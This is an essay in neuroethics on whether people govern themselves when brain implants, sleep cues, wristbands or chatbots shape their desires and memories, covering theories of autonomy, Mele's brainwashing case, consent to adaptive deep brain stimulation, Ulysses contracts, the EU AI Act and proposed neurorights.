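Harry Frankfurt's 1971 test is based on how a person's desires fit together. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A higher-order desire is about other desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt describes two addicts who take the drug they crave. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act. The other is glad of it and would try to bring it back if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the first addict acts against his own will, while the second has made the desire his own by endorsing it. By this test, Anna governs herself when she rings her brother if she wants to be moved by her wish to talk to him.

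The test works well for people who reject their own impulses, such as the man with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual after DBS and didn't want the urges. It also doesn't depend on where a desire came from, which is useful because nobody chose their earliest desires.

John Christman argued in 1991 that the origin of a desire does matter. On his historical test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The test also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Suppose a man discovers that he wants to be a doctor because his parents praised him whenever he bandaged the dog. He may not object to that influence. He probably would object if he discovered that he gave up music because his parents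 forged a rejection letter from a conservatoire.

It can be hard to say what someone would have resisted. If Anna's implant has made her more trusting, she may now be happy about how that happened, although she would have objected before. Christman's conditions help if the current has damaged her ability to reflect, but less if she reflects as well as ever and now cares about different things.

On relational accounts, governing one's own life also depends on relationships and social conditions. This differs from relational agency, which is about getting help to act. Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes three parts of autonomy. Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make important choices. Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that express one's values. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to decide and to answer for one's decisions, which is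 difficult for someone whom nobody takes seriously. On Mackenzie's account, a wife's autonomy is doubtful if she has no money to leave and no sense that her opinion counts, even if she endorses her own obedience and does not mind how she came to be obedient.

Critics of relational accounts worry that outsiders will use these accounts to overrule people who are content. For example, nobody might believe a woman in a strict religious community when she says what she wants. A relational theorist can reply that people can call her circumstances unfair and still respect her decisions, and that the remedy is to give her more options and let her choose. That answers the worry about overruling her, but she may still resent being told that her choices aren't fully her own.

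### Beth's new values

Alfred Mele's manipulation cases are a strong reason to doubt that endorsement is enough for autonomy. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, after much thought, she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented, but she has other interests and works less. Their dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new priorities, she endorses them completely.

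Beth is as autonomous as Ann by Frankfurt's test, since their desires fit together in the same way. Mele disagrees, because Ann's values came from her own thinking, while the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. Asking Beth whether she approves of her new values doesn't help, because the brainwashers also replaced the values she would use to answer.

Frankfurt accepted such results. He held that if a person identifies with her desires, it doesn't matter how she came to do so, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. He has a point, because if Beth lives thoughtfully as a devoted philosopher, it would eventually be insulting to keep telling her that her values belong to the dean. But it is much easier to believe that her values are her own after ten years than on the first morning. If they become more her own as she lives with them, tests them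 and turns down chances to give them up, her history does matter.

An influence can bypass reflection without undermining autonomy. Parents shape their children's values before the children can reflect on them, and most of them grow up to govern their own lives. One difference from Beth's case is that she already had values, which the brainwashers overrode. Another is that a good upbringing leaves people able to question it later.

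The case also doesn't count against most implants. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange a change in themselves, and Anna asked for hers. No existing device can install a set of values, and the patients in the interviews mostly described changes in their moods, confidence and behaviour. Patient X, a hypothetical patient whose implant switched to stimulating her reward circuits, is closer to Beth because nobody asked her about the switch. But it gave her euphoria, not a new set of values, and she could still have come to regret what she did.

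### Does the route into the mind matter?

Current from an electrode can change a person's mood without giving her anything to think about. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel hold that, other things being equal, intervening directly in someone else's mind is worse than influencing it through the senses. A person can usually notice an argument or an advertisement, think about it and reject it. A drug slipped into her drink changes the processes she would use to notice, consider and reject an influence. Bublitz and Merkel think the law should reflect this difference.

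Neil Levy disagrees and defends a principle of parity between internal and external means. The strong version depends on the extended mind thesis. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then altering it is ethically equivalent to altering his brain, other things being equal. The weak version doesn't depend on any theory about where the mind ends. If we object to a change in someone's brain because, for example, it was secret or hard to undo, we should object just as much to a change in her surroundings when the same reason applies.

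The weak version is difficult to reject because it only requires consistency. Bublitz and Merkel could accept it and argue that the objection to bypassing reasoning usually applies to electrodes and seldom to things people see and hear. Much of the dispute is then about how often influences through the senses also bypass reasoning.

Influences that act through the senses seem to bypass people's judgement fairly often. The volunteers who didn't know what their wristbands were for couldn't weigh up the vibration, and neither could the patients who heard clicks in their sleep weigh up the sounds. The woman with Parkinson's disease had almost no chance to resist the sudden despair that an electrode caused. Her case is a good reason to be stricter about strong or badly placed currents, but not to think that a mild current is worse than a skilful lie.

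In this dispute, "direct" can describe an influence that bypasses the sense organs or one that gives the person nothing she can assess. Electrodes are usually direct in both senses, and an argument is direct in neither. A sound played to a sleeper is direct only in the second sense, because it passes through her ears but gives her nothing to assess. The second sense seems more important for autonomy, because governing one's life involves responding to reasons, however they reach the brain.

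### Four cases

Four cases show where these views agree and disagree. In the first, Anna can turn her implant up or down within limits her clinic has set. In the second, she chooses an earpiece that plays words while she sleeps to soften her memories of insults from her partner. In the third, a call centre gives its staff wristbands that let them feel their own heartbeat. A manager secretly slows the wristband's beat before asking a worker to take on extra shifts, and the worker agrees. In the fourth, a chatbot's misleading question has given Anna a false memory of her brother laughing at her during their quarrel, and she cancels his visit.

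| Case | Frankfurt: does the person endorse the desire? | Christman: would the person accept how it arose? | Mackenzie: do the circumstances support autonomy? | Does the influence bypass reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant the patient can adjust | Yes, probably | Yes, unless the current impairs reflection | Yes, if nobody pressures her over the settings | Yes, through the brain |
| Sleep cue the user chose | Yes, probably | Yes, unless she deceived herself | Doubtful if the insults continue | Yes, through the ear |
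| Heartbeat cue an employer alters secretly | Possibly | Probably not | No | At least partly, through the skin |
| False detail from a chatbot | Yes | Probably not | Depends on whether others can correct her | Not obviously |

The adjustable implant is the only case in which the influence acts directly on the brain, yet it is one of the least worrying. Bublitz and Merkel can accept this because they are mainly concerned with what people do to the minds of others, and Anna controls the current herself. For Levy, turning up the implant is no worse in principle than playing a cheerful record, as long as the risks and effects are similar.

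Frankfurt and Christman could disagree about Anna's implant if the dial went too high. Suppose the current makes her euphoric, and she wants more of it and is glad to want it. She resembles the willing addict, so she passes Frankfurt's test. She may fail Christman's, because the euphoria could impair the reflection his test relies on. Christman seems to be right here. Although the clinic's limits restrict what Anna can do with the dial, they are a sensible precaution because they help her stay able to judge whether she wants to use it.

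The sleep cue doesn't fit Frankfurt's test very well, since a less painful memory isn't a desire. The cue could still weaken a desire, such as Anna's wish to leave her partner. If she is now content to stay and approves of feeling that way, Frankfurt would not object. Christman probably wouldn't either, because Anna knew what the cue was for and chose it. He would object if she had deceived herself about why she wanted it.

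On Mackenzie's relational account, Anna's circumstances also matter. If she has nowhere else to live, or her partner has convinced her that she is too sensitive, the cue makes it easier for her to put up with treatment that she has good reason to resist. If the relationship ended years ago, the same words played at the same volume would raise no such concern. The relational account explains this difference better than the other two. The effect may also be too small to determine whether she stays, since Recher and colleagues' volunteers lost only a little of their distress. Anna can't assess the words while she is asleep, but she could think about the whole plan beforehand, so playing them during sleep matters less than her situation at home.

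In the case of the secret heartbeat, the worker could wrongly pass Frankfurt's test. He feels calm, wants to be helpful and is pleased that he does, so he may endorse the desire that leads him to say yes. He probably fails Christman's test, because most people would object if they discovered what the manager had done. But another worker might laugh and say that he needed the money and would have agreed anyway. This second worker would pass Christman's test, yet the manager would still have wronged him. Mackenzie can explain why, because the manager has power over the worker's pay and has secretly turned a device that was supposed to inform him into a way of managing him.

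It isn't clear whether the false heartbeat bypasses the worker's reasoning. If he notices a slow pulse and concludes that the extra shifts don't worry him, he has reasoned sensibly from false evidence. If a slow rhythm soothes people whatever they believe about it, his reasoning played no part. The wristband experiments don't show which explanation is right. Levy thinks it makes little difference, because the secrecy is as objectionable as if the manager had put a sedative in the worker's coffee. A slow false heartbeat doesn't always have an effect, though. If it has none on the worker, he decided for himself, and the manager is guilty only of trying to manipulate him.

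The views differ most on the chatbot case. Anna endorses her anger at her brother. She passes Frankfurt's test for much the same reason as Beth, because the chatbot has changed what she uses to judge her own desires. She probably fails Christman's test, because she would reject the anger if she learned it came from a chatbot's mistake.

If the chatbot made an innocent mistake, Anna's case is a bit like that of a woman who misreads a timetable and misses her train. That woman still governs her own life, so one could argue that Anna has lost accuracy and not autonomy. But the woman discovers her mistake within minutes, whereas Anna's false memory feels to her like her own evidence and has changed what she wants from her brother. It would be worse if a company had planted the detail on purpose to keep her talking, because the company would then be using her memory to control her. Christman's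 test doesn't distinguish deliberate planting from an innocent mistake, since Anna would presumably reject the anger either way.

The error looks more serious on the extended mind view, which holds that a device can be part of a person's mind. Osler imagines LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places. The chatbot adds a museum that doesn't exist, and perhaps a generated picture of him standing in it. If the chatbot is part of how he remembers, the fault is in his memory itself, not just in advice he received. Anna could be in a similar position if she had talked to the chatbot about her family every night for years, but if she had used it only once, it would be more natural to say that it misled her.

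Bublitz and Merkel have the most trouble with this case. The chatbot used ordinary words, which Anna could have questioned, but the false memory may last, as the false memories from the robbery video did, and may change her life more than a burst of current would. They could reply that a question containing a false assumption also bypasses people's reasoning, because people concentrate on answering it. That is plausible, but it means that the important distinction isn't between acting on the brain directly and acting through the senses, which is much of what Levy wanted to show.

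Mackenzie's account draws attention to the people around Anna. A friend who was there during the quarrel could correct her, and her brother could have too if she hadn't cancelled his visit.

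## Can someone consent to a device that will change what they want?

Anna's adjustable implant seemed less worrying than the secret heartbeat partly because she had chosen it. But she chose it before she had felt its effects, and it might change what she cares about, including how she feels about having it. Knowing in advance what life is like with and without a device's effects would help, though one man who had experienced both still faced a terrible choice between them.

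### Manic and mobile, or lucid and bedridden

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in his subthalamic nucleus three years earlier. The stimulation let him move but had made him manic, with grandiose ideas about himself, chaotic behaviour and serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that avoided both problems.

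The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation and have a clear mind, or live in a psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. His doctors didn't think he was competent to decide while manic, so they asked him when the stimulation was off. He chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed.

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon finds this paradoxical, because the man made an autonomous choice that took away his autonomy. His choice resembles an advance directive, in which someone with early dementia, for example, says how doctors should treat her once she can't decide for herself. But the man lost his competence at once, and his doctors could restore it by stopping the current. He accepted mania only because he wanted to move.

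Glannon thinks that because the patient could become competent again, the doctors had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. If he competently refused that offer, they should respect his refusal. The offer is worth making, but it isn't a neutral check, because he would always answer while bedridden, the condition he wanted to escape. His answer could still be a good one, since he presumably remembered the mania and knew about the debts.

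Someone else might have chosen the nursing home. Glannon mentions Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years and refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end because he preferred torment to being unable to think clearly. People weigh such options differently, which is a good reason to let patients decide, even when both options look dreadful to their doctors.

In the Dutch case, Kraemer sees a conflict between authenticity, which she treats as the feeling of being oneself, and autonomy, by which she means mental competence. The man was competent only without stimulation, but perhaps he felt like himself only with it and found life without it alienating. If so, his doctors could not preserve both his competence and his feeling of being himself.

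Her reading is speculative, and he may simply have wanted to get out of bed, but the conflict could still arise for other patients. Many philosophers think autonomy requires both competence and motives that are one's own. If they are right, he had to choose between two parts of autonomy, and his competence alone was not enough to make him autonomous. This is probably a better description of the conflict, though it wouldn't have made his decision any easier.

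### Asking with the device on and off

Maslen and colleagues imagine a woman with anorexia who agrees to deep brain stimulation (DBS). During stimulation she welcomes the change in her desires and asks for more. When the effect wears off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. She has answered clearly both times, and her doctors have no obvious reason to prefer one answer to the other.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, think doctors should look for such conflicts. If a patient with DBS seems unable to make a medical decision, doctors should try changing the state of the device, since this may restore her ability to decide. Sometimes this means turning the device on. For example, a woman whose implant prevents seizures may be able to weigh complicated information only when it is on. Meier and D'Sa suggest that doctors offer to ask even competent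 patients in both states.

Ruth, an invented patient, has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. She can understand her options whether her stimulator is on or off. When it is on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simpler operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. When it is off, she feels able to face a harder operation to remove the cancer.

Ruth's doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her earliest answer or her latest one. They could also write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or look for a treatment she would choose in both states. Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one of these for every patient. Ruth would probably learn the most from seeing her reasons, but the stimulator would always be either on or off when she read them, so she could never compare them from a neutral position.

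Her usual state matters because she would probably recover from the operation with the stimulator on. If the stimulator makes her too miserable to cope with a long recovery, her pessimism could be accurate. But the low mood is a side effect, and her doctors should try hard to fix it before she gives up a chance to have the cancer removed.

Under the law in England and Wales, a competent patient's latest decision overrides her earlier ones, even if she was competent when she made them. This protects Ruth's right to change her mind, but it could make the outcome depend on whether her stimulator happened to be on at her last appointment.

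Asking twice is harder when the implant treats a psychiatric illness. If Anna's doctors switched hers off, her depression might return and put her in danger, so Meier and D'Sa think their method suits such patients less well. They also warn that some effects of stimulation might become permanent after long use. Anna could still ask her doctors to stop the current then, but they might not be able to return her to the state she was in when she first agreed to it.

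### Choosing what one can't yet imagine

Unlike the Dutch patient, most people have to decide before they know what life with the device will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they teach a person what something is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and change her core preferences or goals. Paul's examples include having a child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire.

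People often decide by imagining how each option would turn out and choosing the one they would like best. Paul argues that this doesn't work for transformative choices. Anna has been depressed for so long that she may be unable to imagine an ordinary cheerful week. Even if she could, she would judge it by her present preferences, which the implant might change.

Paul's solution is to choose on the basis of "revelation", that is, whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* argues that this is a problem if it is the only basis for the choice. That seems right, because obligations can matter too. A father might be curious about life with an implant and still refuse it because he has promised to look after his children and fears becoming reckless.

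Anna's present life is also unbearable, which gives her a good reason to accept the implant that doesn't depend on imagining her new life. A person can sensibly leave a burning house without knowing whether she will like where she ends up. Anna can also learn something from other patients, as long as their implants work as hers will.

If the device keeps learning after surgery, other patients are a poorer guide. Their software may have developed differently from Anna's, which in its third year may be doing something nobody has experienced. Test stimulation, like the UCSF patient's, could show her how a burst feels and whether it lifts her mood for an hour, but not what a year with the software would do to her friendships or ambitions.

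### Can Anna tie herself to the mast?

A Ulysses contract is an agreement in which someone limits her own later choices because she expects to choose badly. It is named after Homer's Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast of his ship so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Such a contract could help some patients who receive deep brain stimulation (DBS). *Ulysses contracts and neurotechnology*, a University of Bonn notice for a talk, explains that DBS occasionally makes patients lose control of their impulses, and that some of these patients are reluctant to let anyone change the stimulation.

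Anna might write, "If I sleep less than four hours a night for three nights and start spending my savings, go back to my old settings, even if I say I feel wonderful." The Dutch patient did partly the reverse, knowingly entering the state that had ruined his finances, although the locked ward may have protected him from new debts.

The Online Ethics Center points out that even with such contracts, it is hard to predict who will lose their autonomy, and somebody still has to decide when to step in. In England and Wales, the contract would also fail if Anna were euphoric but still competent, because her latest decision would count. This is frustrating for families, but letting an earlier choice always bind a competent person would be worse in some ways. Someone who had come to love her new life would have to follow a decision she made before she had experienced it.

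*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* makes a similar distinction. Advance instructions may help when a patient has mania that doctors can't treat. But if only her personality has changed, removing the device against her will would be too intrusive, even if she had asked for this beforehand.

Anna can list only the warning signs she thinks of, and a learning device may change her in other ways. Her software might make her indifferent to her brother without affecting her sleep or spending. She could instead name a friend who can ask the clinic to review any worrying change. The friend would notice more than a list could cover, but friends and relatives have their own interests, as with the accountant's wife, who preferred him docile.

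### A goal, a range or each new kind of change?

Anna could consent to a goal, such as staying out of depression, and let the software determine how to reach it. This is easy to understand and might give her the best treatment, but it is far too broad. It would permit software like patient X's, which kept her from becoming depressed but made her euphoric.

She could instead consent to a range of settings. The software might use one pair of contacts, with the UCSF patient's settings as upper limits on the strength, length and daily number of bursts. It could adjust the stimulation freely within those limits. The range has to specify the contacts as well as the current, because for the woman with Parkinson's disease, stimulation two millimetres from the spot that brought relief caused despair.

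But a clinic can't test every combination in a range before Anna goes home. If the software can vary four settings with ten levels each, there are 10,000 combinations. Testing them all, at one every 15 minutes for eight hours a day, would take more than 300 days. Even then, a combination that was harmless in the clinic might affect her differently after her father died.

The third possibility is to ask her again before each new kind of intervention. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* distinguishes software that chooses the means to a set goal from software that also chooses or ranks goals. It argues that a patient can hand over some choices about goals too, if she can understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what the device does. So the software could adjust the timing of Anna's bursts by itself, but should ask her before it starts trying to make her more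 energetic as well as less sad.

"New kind" can mean something different to an engineer and to a patient. Switching to another contact is new to the engineer, though Anna may feel no difference. A slightly stronger current within the agreed range could make her reckless for the first time in her life, even though the engineer considers it routine. It would be safer to ask for her consent again in both situations. The software should stop and prompt for consent before it leaves the range, and the clinic should ask when Anna or someone close to her notices a new sort of effect.

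People may reasonably want to be asked for consent more often when a device changes their mood than when it changes their movement. One researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed imagined a patient saying, "A tremor doesn't represent me," and thought mood and energy were much closer to a person's core sense of who she is.

If a language model interprets the signals, Anna's consent should also cover that. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) gives the example of a brain pattern linked to frustration, which a model could take to mean that someone needs help, wants to do something else or is physically uncomfortable. A patient who has agreed to treatment for depression hasn't obviously agreed to let software decide what her frustration is about.

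### What different safeguards protect

Morente Parra argues in *BCI, Personal Identity and Autonomy. Ulysses on the Ship of Theseus* that informed consent may not be enough to protect people's agency when a device acts on the brain instead of only reading from it. One reason is that consent depends on the patient noticing when something has gone wrong, and the device may affect whether she notices.

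A fixed limit on the current works even if nobody notices anything. It would be most useful to someone like patient X, who was enjoying herself, and least useful against harmful effects at a permitted setting.

An off switch protects someone who notices an effect and dislikes it, but it does little for a person who is happily gambling. Using it can also be risky, since Glannon mentions reports of depression rebounding when patients' stimulators went off. A button that restored the last settings Anna had approved would often be better. Some trials offer a similar option, a switch back to conventional stimulation.

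A log can help Anna and her doctors work out why she changed, though it can't prevent the change. Without one, she would struggle to show that a software change came before her spending spree.

Trial periods without stimulation help a person compare her two sets of wishes, if her illness allows them. Meier and D'Sa note that the effects of the current can take a few hours to wear off, so a five-minute pause may be misleading. A competent patient must also be free to refuse the trial. If her doctors made it a condition of further treatment, they would be pressuring her to risk a relapse.

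Asking patients to renew their consent at intervals is a way to deal with gradual change. Suppose Anna's software makes a small adjustment each week and she is happy with each one. After two years she may have a treatment she would never have accepted at the start. She and the clinic could compare it with the original plan at a yearly appointment, preferably with a friend present. But the device would have been influencing her for a year by then, so the clinic shouldn't rely on her approval alone.

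None of this helps if the company goes bankrupt. The woman with the seizure-warning implant had to give it up although she still wanted it. A patient who wants to stop needs a surgeon to remove the implant and someone to pay for the operation, and her right to withdraw consent is worth little without them. Companies could set aside money for repairs, batteries and removal before they implant the first device. Even safe removal wouldn't restore the patient's brain exactly, because electrodes leave scars.

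### What does the law protect?

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's decisions. The ban applies only when the techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29, which helps explain the ban, mentions brain–machine interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make such manipulation easier.

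The ban might not help the call-centre worker whose manager secretly slowed his wristband's vibration, because a simple program can do that without AI and a few extra shifts may not count as significant harm. It is also unclear how the ban applies to an electrical pulse that nobody can feel, because the recital's examples of hidden stimuli are sounds, images and video.

The recital adds that the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, such as requiring the patient's explicit consent. For an implant like X's, the question is again whether her consent covered the new strategy.

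Medical implants in the EU also have to meet the rules for medical devices. In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues want the EU to revise these rules and to distinguish treatment from enhancement. The distinction would matter for consent because Anna has a severe illness to weigh against the risk of unwanted changes, while a healthy person who wants to concentrate better has much less to gain.

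UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for free and informed consent and for protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes. It is broader than the AI Act's ban but isn't binding, so Anna couldn't sue a company for ignoring it unless her country had put its advice into law.

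Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its brain-reading headsets. Girardi's complaint was about what the headset recorded, so the ruling leaves open how the court would treat a device that altered someone's moods after he had agreed to use it.

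### Do people need new rights over their minds?

In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed new human rights for neurotechnology, two of which bear directly on these devices. Guevara and Muñoz explain that the first, a right to mental integrity, would give people with mental illness access to treatment and protect everyone's mind from harm. The second, a right to psychological continuity, would protect a person's experience of herself as the same person over time. Ienca and Andorno worry, for example, about technologies that remove, alter or replace the memories by which people recognise themselves. Parfit meant something different by psychological continuity, since a woman could keep nearly all her memories and beliefs and still feel that she had become someone else.

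One objection is that existing rights already provide this protection. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects "physical and mental integrity", and human rights treaties protect freedom of thought. Patients can also sue a doctor who treats them without consent. On this view, courts need only apply existing rights to new devices, and adding a long list of new rights could make the existing ones look narrower than they are.

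The objection is strong for mental integrity, at least in Europe, where the right already exists in almost the same words. Ienca and Andorno could rightly answer that those words give a judge very little guidance on an implant that changes its own settings, but a new right in equally general words wouldn't give much more.

Existing law covers psychological continuity less clearly, so there is a better case for adding it, though much depends on what it would forbid. Guevara and Muñoz say that memory technologies must come with a guarantee against discontinuity that would destroy essential features of someone's identity. If that applied to brain implants even when the patient wanted to change, it could have kept implants from some of the people with OCD who said they had changed "totally" and were glad. It might also have overruled the Dutch patient.

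The right makes more sense as protection against changes a person hasn't agreed to. Anna could then have the implant, and a company that secretly updated the implant's software to make her more trusting would violate her right even if she ended up happier. A court would still have to decide whether her original consent covered the update, so she would be much better protected if she and her clinic had written down what the software could change without her further consent.
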